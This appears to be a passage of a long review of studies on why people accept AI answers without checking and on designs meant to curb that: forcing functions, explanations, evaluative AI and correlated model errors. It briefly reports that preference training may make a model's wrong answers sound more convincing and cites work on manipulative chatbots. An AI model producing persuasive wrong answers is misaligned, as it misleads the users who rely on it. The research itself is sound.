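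Zhu and colleagues mostly used language models as raters, and compared them with 19 students who judged answers to competition mathematics problems. Agreement between the models and the students was about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the models are only a rough substitute for people. Justifications did not raise the students' accuracy, perhaps because the students could work out many of the problems themselves. They judged 83.6% of answers correctly without justifications and 80.9% with them.

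Among seven models, the more accurate ones tended to score lower on verifiability, mainly because raters missed more of their wrong answers. Training one model on human preferences reduced the share of previously overlooked mistakes that raters caught, from 72% to 60%. The researchers suspect that this training makes wrong answers sound more convincing.

That is plausible, but an accurate model no longer makes the easy mistakes, and those that remain may be harder to detect however the model explains them. The scores for the strongest models can also depend on very few cases. If a model gets 95% of 200 questions right, half of its score depends on the 10 wrong answers in the top row of the table.

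Rewriting justifications in simpler or more structured language didn't reliably help. On school arithmetic, simplifying them lowered the score by 0.06 to 0.08, possibly because it removed details that revealed mistakes. Making the least confident answers sound uncertain usually raised the score by less than 0.02. Steyvers and colleagues, who tested people instead of language models, found a more encouraging result on wording.

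Two methods that added new information worked better. For mathematics, a model compared the solution with several other attempts at the same problem and rewrote the justification to point out where they disagreed. This raised the score by 0.02 to 0.08, but it did not consistently help with factual questions, where the reader needs to know which claims are true. For factual questions, a stronger model checked each claim and marked the false ones in the text, which raised the score by 0.03 to 0.09. As with the blue line in the maze experiments, a developer whose system can detect these mistakes could use it to correct the answer instead.

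## Can a system get people to think before they accept its answer?

An explanation can't help people who never look at it, and most systems let people accept an answer without looking. A cognitive forcing function is a design feature that interrupts quick acceptance, for instance by making people give their own answer first. The idea comes from medicine, where wrong diagnoses often result from faulty reasoning rather than missing knowledge. Hospitals can train doctors to recognize common biases, and they can also add a step to the decision, such as a checklist, a pause before the diagnosis becomes final, or a requirement to explicitly rule out an alternative. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) cite studies in which such steps improved diagnoses more than training did, and they test whether the same approach works with AI.

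### Three obstacles to quick acceptance

Participants saw a photograph of a meal. They had to remove the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with one that was low in carbohydrate but similar in flavor, choosing each from about ten options. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognized and suggested four replacements, showing how much carbohydrate each would save and how similar it would taste.

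In 75% of cases, the AI identified the right ingredient to remove. When it was wrong, it had failed to recognize that ingredient. For example, it might miss the rice on a plate of salmon, beans and rice, and suggest replacing the beans. Anyone who compared its list of ingredients with the photograph could see that one was missing.

Some people saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, in some cases with a note of the AI's confidence when it was unsure. The researchers compared this with three forcing designs. In one, people saw the AI's suggestion only if they clicked a button. In another, they chose an answer before seeing the suggestion and could then change it. In the third, they waited 30 seconds while seeing a message that the AI was processing the image.

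The analysis covered 199 online workers. Each answered two sets of 12 scored questions, with a different design for each set, and the AI was wrong on 3 questions per set. The table shows the results for choosing which ingredient to remove. The last row is calculated from the two rows above it because the paper doesn't report those figures.

| | No AI | Explanation shown immediately | Forcing designs |
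|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong AI answers accepted (overreliance) | – | 64% | 48% |
| Accuracy on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Accuracy where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accuracy where the AI was right (approximate) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

The forcing designs cut overreliance by 16 percentage points and more than tripled accuracy on questions the AI got wrong. But people without any AI did much better on those questions. Seeing the AI's wrong suggestions immediately lowered people's accuracy by 41 points, and the forcing designs recovered 19 of those points.

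Overall accuracy hardly changed. The approximate figures suggest that people also rejected more right answers, with underreliance rising from about 28% to 33%. That rise could be due to chance, but it would explain the small change in overall accuracy. Gaining 19 points on a quarter of the questions adds almost 5 points overall, and losing 5 points on the other three-quarters takes away almost 4.

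The three designs didn't differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show which works best. It also doesn't show that people examined the explanations more carefully. They may have thought harder about the meal, and anyone who never clicked the button couldn't have copied the AI. The researchers excluded 49 of their 260 recruits for repeatedly choosing ingredients that weren't on the plate. Some of those people were probably making little effort, and forcing functions need to work for them too.

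### Who benefits and who objects

Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests. People found the forcing designs more complex, but there was no significant difference in their wish to use the system frequently (3.62 with the forcing designs and 3.78 without them, on a scale from 1 to 5) or their trust in its suggestions (3.72 and 3.91).

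The main evidence is that people who liked or trusted a system more did worse when its AI was wrong. This correlation could appear even if the design had no effect on anyone's opinion, because people who trust an AI are more likely to accept its mistakes.

The researchers also split participants into two halves by need for cognition. Each cell in the table shows the result with an immediate explanation, then the result with a forcing design.

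| | Low need for cognition | High need for cognition |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong AI answers accepted | 50% → 37% | 77% → 57% |
| Right ingredient removed where the AI was wrong | 9% → 26% | 8% → 29% |
| Removal and replacement both right where the AI was wrong | 3% → 6% | 2% → 11% |
| Wish to use the system frequently (1 to 5) | 3.73 → 3.86 | 3.75 → 3.44 |

The paper concludes that forcing functions mostly help people who enjoy thinking, and so could widen the gap between them and everyone else. But the two groups gained similar amounts in choosing which ingredient to remove, 17 and 21 points. The difference is clearer for getting both choices right, where they gained 3 and 9 points. The researchers tested each group separately, which doesn't establish that one gained more than the other.

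People with a high need for cognition accepted more of the AI's mistakes, the opposite of what the rule-of-thumb account would predict. This may be partly because people with a lower need for cognition made more mistakes of their own. With immediate explanations, when the AI was wrong, they chose a different wrong ingredient 38% of the time, compared with 16% for people with a high need for cognition. Someone who picks carelessly from ten options will rarely match the AI, so their low overreliance is weak evidence that they check its answers carefully.

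The dislike of forcing functions came from people who enjoy thinking, who trusted these designs less and wanted to use them less. The other group's ratings didn't change significantly. Perhaps those who enjoy thinking resent having to wait because they would have thought about the meal anyway. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that stricter measures might suit people with a low need for cognition, who may need them more and don't seem to mind them.

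Stricter measures may still not make people think. If a system holds back its answer for 30 seconds, the user can look at their phone. If it requires a first answer, they can enter anything and then switch to the AI's. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, describes an experiment in which 373 participants judged the risk of violence in psychiatric patients. Three designs meant to force people to think failed to reduce the bias that the AI's recommendations introduced, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. Adding effort may therefore be least helpful to the people most likely to defer.

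### Adding effort or removing it

Forcing functions make an answer slower or harder to accept. The highlighted routes in the maze experiments instead made a wrong answer easier to catch. Vasconcelos and colleagues presented them as evidence that explanations can reduce overreliance without forcing functions.

De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, tested a design between the two, giving people only part of an explanation in the hope that filling in the rest would make them think. In one study, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network whose links had different lengths. In the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. Everyone saw a suggested solution with no explanation, a partial explanation or a full explanation.

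Partial explanations significantly reduced overreliance compared with none, but people caught more mistakes when they were given full explanations. If the main problem were that people don't make enough effort, partial explanations should have worked better, because they left people more to do.

Suppose an AI recommends a route between two towns and gives its length as 41 kilometers. Someone who can see the whole route can add up the distances and compare the total with another route's. But if the AI shows only the first half, they have to find the rest before they can start checking, and they may give up or make a mistake of their own.

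Partial explanations may also have done better than none because of the information they gave, rather than the effort of completing them. Half a route gives people a useful start on checking the system's answer. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to make people work harder without telling them anything new.

Making checking easier isn't always enough, however. In the meal experiment, comparing a short list with a photograph should have taken a few seconds, but people who saw the list immediately still accepted 64% of the AI's mistakes. Some of them probably didn't know which ingredient had the most carbohydrate, since people working alone identified it only about half the time on those questions. Others may not have compared the list with the photograph, and a forcing function could help them.

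### Slowing people down with a chatbot's advice

Later experiments applied similar ideas to language models. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), 400 online workers answered two difficult law-school questions and estimated how many beans were in two jars. They answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o and then answered again. The advice on the law-school questions was deliberately wrong about half the time.

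One group saw ordinary advice, with a recommended answer and an explanation. A second saw the same advice followed by a reminder to verify it. A third saw red and pink highlighting on words the model had generated with less certainty. The last group saw an "implicit answer", an argument for one option that didn't name it, so they had to work out which option it supported.

The table shows what happened on the law-school questions when a person's first answer differed from the AI's.

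| Advice | Overreliance | Underreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 56% | 34% |
| With a reminder to verify | 44% | 29% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 38% | 48% |
| Implicit answer | 37% | 42% |

Highlighting and implicit answers significantly reduced overreliance. People also seemed to reject more of the right advice, though the increase wasn't significant for either design. If the figures are accurate, an implicit answer leads to better decisions than ordinary advice only when the AI is right in fewer than about 70% of disagreements. Above that rate, the extra right answers people reject would outnumber the extra wrong ones they catch.

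The reminder to verify was the only design that improved the balance between following right and wrong advice. This is weak evidence that one sentence works better than more elaborate designs, because the result has a p-value of 0.04, is one of 36 comparisons in the paper's main table, and did not appear in the bean estimates. Bo and colleagues also warn that people may learn to ignore a message that appears every time.

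With the jars, an implicit answer gave every step of the calculation except the last. When any move towards the AI's estimate was counted as reliance, overreliance fell from 85% to 57%, but underreliance rose from 9% to 33%. Some people apparently decided that finishing the calculation wasn't worth the effort and kept their own estimate. Making advice harder to use doesn't necessarily make people evaluate it, because they can ignore it.

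None of the designs significantly improved final accuracy on either task. People rated all three as less helpful than ordinary advice. On the law-school questions, their confidence rose more after wrong decisions about whether to follow the AI than after right ones. Everyone had to answer alone first, which is itself a forcing function, so the experiment measures only what the other designs add to answering alone first.

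Kokje and colleagues (2026) found the same trade-off in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*. Delaying the AI's advice and showing it only for some cases reduced overreliance, but people also ignored correct advice more often. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work in which forcing functions may have worsened automation bias, and mentions "alert fatigue" among physicians.

### Questions about an AI's plan

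When a language model writes a report, there may be no single answer to accept or reject. Many systems first show a plan of their steps, and people can approve a sensible-looking plan as carelessly as any other output. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether questions about the plan would help people notice its flaws.

The 214 participants reviewed plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as analyzing product reviews and tidying up the minutes of a council meeting. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error, which carried over into the draft. One had a wrong step, one left out an essential step and one included irrelevant steps.

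People first rated how ready the work was. One group then had to pick a step in the plan and identify an assumption behind it, either from a list or in their own words. A second group chose the most important step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both exercises, and a control group did neither. Everyone then rated the work again and wrote feedback, which the researchers used to judge whether each person had noticed the error.

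Overreliance was lowest among people who looked for assumptions and highest among those who considered what might go wrong. Only the difference between these two groups was significant. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumption exercise reduced overreliance most effectively, but it didn't do significantly better than no exercise. The test also counted each person's three judgments of flawed plans as if they came from three people, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

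A second analysis in the paper, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, seems to contradict the first. It gives an accuracy of 33% for the assumption exercise, 42% for both exercises, 52% for the control group and 58% for the what-if exercise, almost the reverse of the original order. It also shows people doing better on the tasks with errors, while the original figures show them doing worse. Both reversals would make sense if the second analysis had modeled wrong judgments instead of right ones by mistake. In that case, the adjusted results would favor the assumption exercise, but the paper doesn't mention this possibility. Until the discrepancy is resolved, the experiment is weak evidence for any of the exercises.

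Interviews with 12 other people give a better idea of how the exercises might work. Five of them had started with the draft rather than the plan. The exercises prompted people to return to steps they had skipped and to the source documents. One participant had skimmed a draft without knowing how to check it. When asked about assumptions, they noticed that the AI seemed to have assumed access to information that wasn't in the source.

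This kind of question slows people down and also gives them somewhere to start. But asking more questions wasn't clearly better. In the main experiment, people rated the two exercises together as the most helpful, but doing both didn't significantly reduce overreliance.

### Evidence instead of a recommendation

All these designs still steer people towards the AI's answer. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI! Hypothesis-Driven Decision Support* (Miller, 2023) proposes leaving the answer out. Miller describes two friends with good judgment. Bluster always tells you what to do and then justifies it, as most AI systems that explain themselves do. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you evidence for and against it. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they would prefer, only three chose Bluster.

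Miller calls the alternative "evaluative AI". Suppose a doctor suspects that a breathless patient has pneumonia. An evaluative system might list the fever and cough as evidence for pneumonia and the clear X-ray as evidence against it. The doctor could then ask about heart failure and see the evidence for and against it. The system might also help narrow down the possible diagnoses, but the doctor would choose among them.

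The argument for this approach rests on research into how experts make decisions. Experts tend to think of a few likely possibilities by intuition and then look for evidence for or against each one. An early recommendation can make them fixate on one possibility and look only for evidence that supports it. Ordinary explanations make this worse if they give only reasons why the AI's answer is right and the others are wrong.

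Miller also doubts that designers should try to replace intuition with slow, analytical thinking. In one study of stomach and bowel conditions, doctors who relied on intuition made better diagnoses than those who reasoned step by step from hypotheses. Evaluative AI would let experts suggest a diagnosis by intuition, and the system would then help them test it.

People can still defer to a system that gives them evidence without a recommendation. If the system overlooks a symptom or invents one, the doctor may accept its list of evidence as readily as a diagnosis. People may also ask only about the answer they already favor. A novice may not think of the right possibility, whereas Bluster would at least have suggested a possibility.

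Tests of related designs have had mixed results. In Gajos and Mamykina's experiments, explanations without recommendations helped people learn. Two-sided arguments from ChatGPT helped people catch its mistakes but also made them doubt its correct answers. *Criticality* describes a system that finds evidence for each claim in a person's reasoning and labels it as supporting, neutral or contradictory. In a test with 13 people, the system led to better reasons for decisions than ChatGPT 5 Pro did, though better reasons don't guarantee a correct decision.

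Miller intends evaluative AI for important, infrequent decisions that people have time to consider and are accountable for. It would suit a difficult diagnosis better than routine loan applications.

### What people give up

The cost-benefit model shows why these designs can improve decisions and still annoy people. The loan officer in the earlier example deferred because accepting the AI's answer was worth 0.6, while solving the case alone, at an effort of 0.2, was worth only 0.5.

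If the bank makes the officer answer first, they spend the effort whether or not they then switch to the AI's answer. Switching is now worth only 0.4, and keeping their own answer is worth 0.5, so they do better to keep it. Their accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, but they end up with 0.5 instead of 0.6, so they have good reason to dislike the design.

An officer who answers first also knows to look again at the applications where the AI disagrees. If the decision is yes-or-no and the officer and the AI make mistakes independently, they will disagree on 29 of every 100 applications, and those 29 will include 17 of the AI's 20 mistakes.

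A 30-second wait delays people who accept the answer as much as people who check it, so by itself it gives nobody a reason to check. It helps only if people use the time to think. The table compares how the main designs affect people who accept the answer and people who check it.

| Design | Effort of accepting | Effort of checking | Signs of whether people would keep using it |
|---|---|---|---|
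| Own answer first | As much as solving the task | Lower, as people can compare two answers | People rated the three forcing designs, taken together, as more complex |
| 30-second wait | Slightly higher | Same, unless people think while waiting | As above |
| AI's answer on request | One click | Same | As above |
| Full explanation that exposes errors | Same | Much lower | People gave up pay to have one in the mazes |
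| Reminder to verify | Same | Same | People rated it less helpful and may learn to ignore it |
| Implicit answer | Higher, as people must work it out | Probably higher | People rated it less helpful, and some ignored the advice |
| Question about assumptions | Slightly higher | Possibly lower, as it directs attention to a step | Half of 12 interviewees preferred it |
| Evaluative AI | No answer to accept | Lower if the evidence is sound | Most of Miller's audience liked the idea |

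The last column is the least certain because the experiments by Buçinca, Bo, Ghosh and their colleagues lasted about an hour at most, and paid participants can't easily switch to another product. The psychologist Giuseppe Riva says in *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, published in Communications of the ACM, that professionals in fields such as medicine and law may put up with obstacles, but consumers usually abandon systems that demand mental effort, however useful the effort might be.

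One response is to interrupt people less often. Buçinca and colleagues propose using forcing functions only for the small share of decisions where they are likely to improve the outcome, taking into account the AI's uncertainty and the user's need for cognition. Communications of the ACM describes a system from the same Harvard group that used probe questions to estimate how much each person relied on the AI and intervened more with those who relied on it heavily.

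The organization that deploys the system also needs a reason to make people answer first. A bank can require this of its loan officers, and has reason to, because it bears most of the loss from a bad loan. A company that sells a chatbot has less reason to slow its users down if they can switch to a competitor that answers immediately.

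## Is deferring without checking a bias or a reasonable choice?

Whether quick acceptance is a mistake depends partly on why people do it, though designs that slow people down treat it as one. Suppose a tired loan officer approves an application without opening the payslip. On the rule-of-thumb account, the officer lacks the motivation to look, while on the cost-benefit account, the officer expects too little from looking. Both accounts may describe the same state of mind, so researchers can tell them apart only where they predict different behavior.

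### Where the accounts disagree

| What changes | Rule-of-thumb account | Cost-benefit account |
|---|---|---|
| The AI adds an empty explanation | People with little motivation or ability accept more answers | No change, because checking is no easier |
| Being right pays more | People who are able to examine the explanation do so | People put effort into whatever pays, including solving the task alone |
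| The explanation makes errors easier to see | No change among people who never look | More people check, so they accept fewer wrong answers |

Empty explanations should distinguish the accounts best, but experiments with them have had mixed results. Even a clear result might not show which account is right, because the explainability heuristic can be one of the beliefs about the AI that people use to weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. Someone who believes that systems that explain themselves are usually accurate will expect to gain less from checking.

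Rewards are less useful for telling the accounts apart. A bonus wouldn't reduce a bias that people couldn't control, but it should reduce deference under both accounts. The accounts differ mainly on where the extra effort goes, which the maze experiments didn't measure.

Neither view easily explains the results of one large experiment. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to review emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. A bonus for good performance had no consistent effect. The bonus may have been too small, or trying harder may not have helped people find the errors.

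Another of their results fits the cost-benefit account better. Participants who had to supply a correction whenever they flagged a figure as wrong accepted more wrong figures than those who only had to flag them. But this rule added work only to rejecting a figure, so some people may have checked it, spotted an error and let it pass to avoid correcting it. That isn't deference in the sense of accepting an answer unchecked.

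People's attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than their demographics did, and skeptics caught more errors. Beck and colleagues measured these attitudes about a week before the task, so the task can't have produced them, as it might have in Shaw and Nave's experiments. The link between attitudes and performance fits both accounts, because a favorable attitude could be a cue to trust the AI or an estimate of how often it is right.

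People accepted fewer wrong suggestions in the mazes when a red line replaced written directions and made errors clearer, which favors the cost-benefit account. But a very obvious error can itself become a surface cue, as in one version of the mazes, where blue marked wrong routes beyond the wall.

A compromise is that people decide when to rely on a rule of thumb by weighing the effort of checking against the benefit. "Trust a system that gives explanations" is then one strategy among several, attractive because it takes almost no effort. If so, empty explanations should increase acceptance most when checking is difficult and little is at stake, and have no effect when a glance would settle the question. To test this, an experiment would have to vary the explanation, the difficulty of checking and the reward together.

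The compromise also allows for the effort of working out whether a check is worthwhile, which is a problem for the cost-benefit account. An officer can't do that calculation for every application and probably relies on a habit, such as checking large loans and approving small ones.

### Can the cost-benefit account explain any result?

Critics could object that a cost-benefit account is flexible enough to explain any result. For example, Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that explanations failed in Bansal's experiment because judging reviews was too easy and the law-school explanations were too complicated. Both suggestions are plausible, but they were made after the results were known, which gives the objection some support.

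Forcing functions are a clearer case. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that they reduced overreliance in Buçinca's meal experiment by making the task harder. On the next page, they suggest that forcing functions make relying on the AI take more effort. That should reduce deference, whereas a harder task should increase it, as it did in larger mazes, unless an explanation saves people the extra work. The account could therefore also have explained an increase in overreliance.

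The objection is weaker against the maze experiments. Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted that people would catch more errors with highlighted routes than with written directions, and the results could have proved them wrong. Some of their other predictions failed. The objection applies mainly when researchers use the account to interpret old experiments in which nobody measured effort.

Measuring in advance how much effort each approach takes would fix this. A separate group of people could do the task by accepting the AI's answer, by checking it with the explanation, and by solving the problem alone. The researchers would record how long each approach took, how demanding people found it and how many errors they caught. They could then predict how often new participants would defer under each design, and publish the prediction before testing it.

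Suppose accepting an answer takes 3 seconds and checking it takes 45, a difference of 42 seconds. A forced wait of 30 seconds makes accepting take 33 seconds. If people wait idly and then start checking, checking takes 75 seconds and the difference is still 42, so the wait should not reduce deference. If they check during the wait, checking still takes 45 seconds and the difference falls to 12, so deference should fall. The preliminary measurements would show which happens, so nobody would have to decide afterwards whether the wait had made the task harder or reduced the time saved by deferring.

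Time doesn't capture how unpleasant people find the work, but effort discounting can measure that in money. Vasconcelos and colleagues used it in their last study to measure what explanations were worth to people. Researchers could start by using it to ask how much pay people would give up to accept an answer instead of checking it. If a design greatly reduced that amount but people deferred as often as before, that would cast serious doubt on the account.

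The rule-of-thumb account also needs separate evidence that people lacked motivation. If the only evidence is that they accepted a wrong answer, lack of motivation doesn't explain why they accepted it.

### Do people judge the effort correctly?

People act on the effort they expect, which may differ from the effort a task takes. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared expected and actual effort in three preregistered studies with 2,691 people. The studies used 24 simple tasks that people could finish alone in under five minutes, such as adding 27 and 56, naming an Olympic medalist or summarizing a paragraph.

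In one study, 600 people predicted how much time and mental effort a set of tasks would take, with and without a chatbot. Another 1,001 people did the tasks after being randomly assigned to work alone or with GPT-4o.

| | Alone | With AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted time | 99.0 s | 43.3 s | 55.7 s |
| Actual time | 93.7 s | 86.2 s | 7.5 s |
| Predicted effort (7-point scale) | 2.66 | 1.76 | 0.90 |
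| Actual effort (7-point scale) | 2.36 | 1.74 | 0.62 |

People expected the AI to save more than seven times as much time as it did, and the actual saving was small enough to be due to chance. They estimated their own speed well but thought the AI would be twice as fast as it was. When estimating effort, they correctly judged how easy the AI would be to use but overestimated how hard the task would be without it.

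On the easier tasks, people took 70 seconds with the AI and 60 without it. They spent much of the time with the AI writing the prompt, and 41% of prompts were copies of the instructions.

People may also use AI more than they expect to. When 498 people could choose whether to use the chatbot for each task, they used it on 47% of tasks, while a separate group who were asked about their preferences said they would use it on 33%. Because the groups were different, the gap doesn't show that any individual misjudged their own habits.

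Experience didn't correct the mistake. In the last study, people who had to use AI for their first two tasks chose it for 44.5% of later easy tasks, compared with 27.7% for people who had done the first two alone. They were also less likely to agree that working alone was faster.

Using AI on these tasks may have been less wasteful than it seems. It reduced effort in the randomized comparison, and some people would spend ten more seconds to think less. The researchers also excluded wrong and careless answers, which were about twice as common among people working alone (4.7%, versus 2.3% with AI), so the time comparison doesn't reflect any improvement in quality. Finally, the study was about opening a chatbot, which takes time that people save when the AI's answer appears automatically.

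Still, the study shows that people can choose strategically and still choose badly. People who overestimate the effort of thinking for themselves will defer too often, even if they weigh that effort perfectly against the benefits. If they always defer, they never find out that the task was easier than they thought.

### A bad outcome or a bad policy?

Deferring to a model can be a good policy even if it sometimes leads people to accept a wrong answer. Fok and Weld would judge reliance by its expected results, and they ask whether it was inappropriate to see the best doctor in the world if you get an unlucky result.

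What someone should expect depends on what they know. A camera's automatic exposure is usually right, so leaving it on is a good policy. But it can go wrong in snow, where experienced photographers override it. Someone who knows this and still leaves it on in the snow has a bad policy, because noticing the snow takes no effort. Similarly, a loan officer who knows that an AI rarely approves bad loans but often refuses good ones could accept its approvals and check only its refusals.

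The best case for deference starts with Holstein and colleagues' proof, in their model, that accepting a less accurate AI's answers can be rational if solving the task takes enough effort. People also often make things worse when they override an AI. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, participants overrode 30.5% of the AI's answers, with right answers accounting for 20.8 percentage points and wrong ones for 9.7. These figures imply that they overrode about 39% of its wrong answers and 28% of its right ones, so they had some ability to tell them apart. But the AI was right about three times as often as it was wrong, and they would have done better to accept every answer.

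The best evidence that deferring without checking is a bias comes from an experiment in which people could always avoid both by declining to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people about minor visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform, and chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong.

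Across the five experiments, people without AI declined to answer 17% to 44% of the questions, compared with 1% to 8% for people with AI, whether they had to ask for the AI's answer or saw it automatically.

In one of the experiments, some people gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. Those with AI declined only 2% of questions and were right 17% of the time, so they lost about 6 cents per question. They would have lost nothing by declining every question. Their confidence averaged 73.5 out of 100, compared with 37.7 for people without AI, who were right about twice as often.

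Saving effort can't explain this, because saying "I don't know" takes no more effort than accepting an answer. People must have believed the AI. When they were paid for accuracy, they consulted it less, 4.9 times in six questions instead of 5.4, but they still relied on it for most questions.

The experiment by Marcoccia and colleagues shows that people were badly mistaken about this AI, but not that they were unreasonable to believe it. The researchers argue that deferring can't be sensible delegation because the advice was nearly always wrong, but this judges the choice to defer by its outcome. Several leading models they tried often got most of the questions right, so someone used to those models had some reason to trust the answers.

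The deference in Shaw and Nave's last experiment is harder to justify this way. The chatbot was wrong about half the time, while people were right 64% of the time when they answered alone. Yet even with payment and feedback, they followed 58% of its wrong answers. Under the model of accepting or solving, following such a chatbot without checking makes sense only if the saved effort is worth at least 14% of the reward for a right answer. However, people had only seven questions in which to learn how unreliable the chatbot was.

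### What happens to skill and persistence

Deferring to an AI can work for one decision but be a poor policy over a career, because people who let an AI do the work miss the practice. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested this in three randomized experiments with 1,222 people. Some participants worked on fraction problems or reading questions with access to GPT-5, which could give them the answer immediately, while others worked alone. After about ten minutes, those with the AI lost access without warning, and everyone was given three more problems, which they could skip without penalty.

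| Final three problems | Solved after using AI | Solved after working alone | Skipped after using AI | Skipped after working alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions (307 people) | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeated (585 people) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading (168 people) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. It excluded people who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could pass that test by copying its answers. The second experiment screened participants with a test without AI, and the difference in problems solved fell from 16 points to 6. The difference in skipping was no longer significant.

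How people used the AI seemed to matter. In the second experiment, the 61% who said they mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who had worked alone. These groups had done about equally well before the AI was introduced. But participants chose how to use it, so the difference may reflect their attitudes to the task.

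The people who worked alone had just practiced on 5 to 12 problems. Those who used the AI may have missed a chance to improve rather than lost skills they already had, and losing the AI without warning may have annoyed them. The experiments also ended within minutes, so they don't show how long the effect lasts. But missing practice is still a disadvantage of deferring, and someone who compares only the effort and accuracy of a single answer will overlook it.

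Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, which makes working alone feel harder. If so, deferring to a model now makes checking its answers seem harder later. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) models a similar loop, in which people either keep learning or end up delegating permanently, depending on their initial skill and reliance on AI.

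Occasional deference may do no harm. In Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026), *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, 132 people used logical clues to put six objects in order. Some could ask an AI, which was always right, to reveal part of the solution. People who asked for help on more than 40% of the puzzles later placed 4.15 objects correctly without it, compared with 4.99 for people of similar initial ability who hadn't used AI. The heavy users were also slower. People who asked for help less often did about as well as non-users of similar initial ability.

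People chose how much to use the AI, so those who were struggling to learn may have asked for more help. In the randomized part of the experiment, people with less help available didn't learn more. Those who could have three objects revealed did no worse afterwards, on average, than people with no AI. Those who could have only one revealed did somewhat worse, though that difference could be due to chance.

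Losing a skill is sometimes acceptable. Few people need to do long division by hand, and someone who always has a reliable AI may reasonably let other skills go. But to check the AI's work, a person has to know enough to recognize a mistake. An officer who forgets what caretakers usually earn will no longer notice an extra zero in the income on a caretaker's application.

### When other people bear the cost

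Deferring can also be reasonable for the person who defers but bad for others. Huang and colleagues illustrate their model with an AI that is right 65% of the time and a worker who is right 75% of the time. The worker gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure, while the employer gains 14 or loses 12. The employer also bears 30% of the cost of the worker's effort.

Suppose doing the task takes effort worth 3 and the worker can't spot the AI's errors. Working alone is worth 1.5 to the worker, and handing the task to the AI is worth 3.1. The worker makes no mistake in reasoning by choosing the AI, but that choice lowers the task's value to the employer from 6.6 to 4.9. The employer can respond by changing the pay or requiring checks, but a loan applicant whom a bank wrongly rejects usually can't do either.

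Deference can also reduce what a whole community knows. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model people who learn about their own situation and in doing so add a little to the general knowledge others can use. A programmer who works through a bug and posts the solution online does both. If an AI gives good personal advice, each person can sensibly put less effort into learning, because part of the benefit of that effort goes to other people. But shared knowledge then shrinks, and in the worst case it disappears. In the model, welfare can therefore be highest when the AI's advice is less accurate than it could be.

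This result is theoretical and depends on people sharply reducing their effort when AI improves. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) stresses that professional norms, curiosity and institutional duties could keep people learning anyway.

Errors also do more damage when many people accept the same ones. When loan officers make mistakes independently, an applicant whom one bank wrongly refuses can try another, but if the officers all defer to the same model, every bank may refuse that applicant.

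Using different models helps less than it might seem, because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more often on their errors, even when they came from different companies.

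The researchers also simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would have received no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. But some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, and sensible human recruiters would have agreed about them too. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) argues that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one would expect if nothing were wrong. Some questions are difficult enough that many models will get them wrong.

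Even so, when models share errors, a second model is a weaker check than a person whose mistakes are independent. Shared errors also make each human check more valuable to others than to the person doing it. An officer who finds that a widely used model misreads a certain kind of payslip, and reports it, could prevent the same mistake at hundreds of banks. But an officer who considers only the current application has no reason to take that benefit into account.
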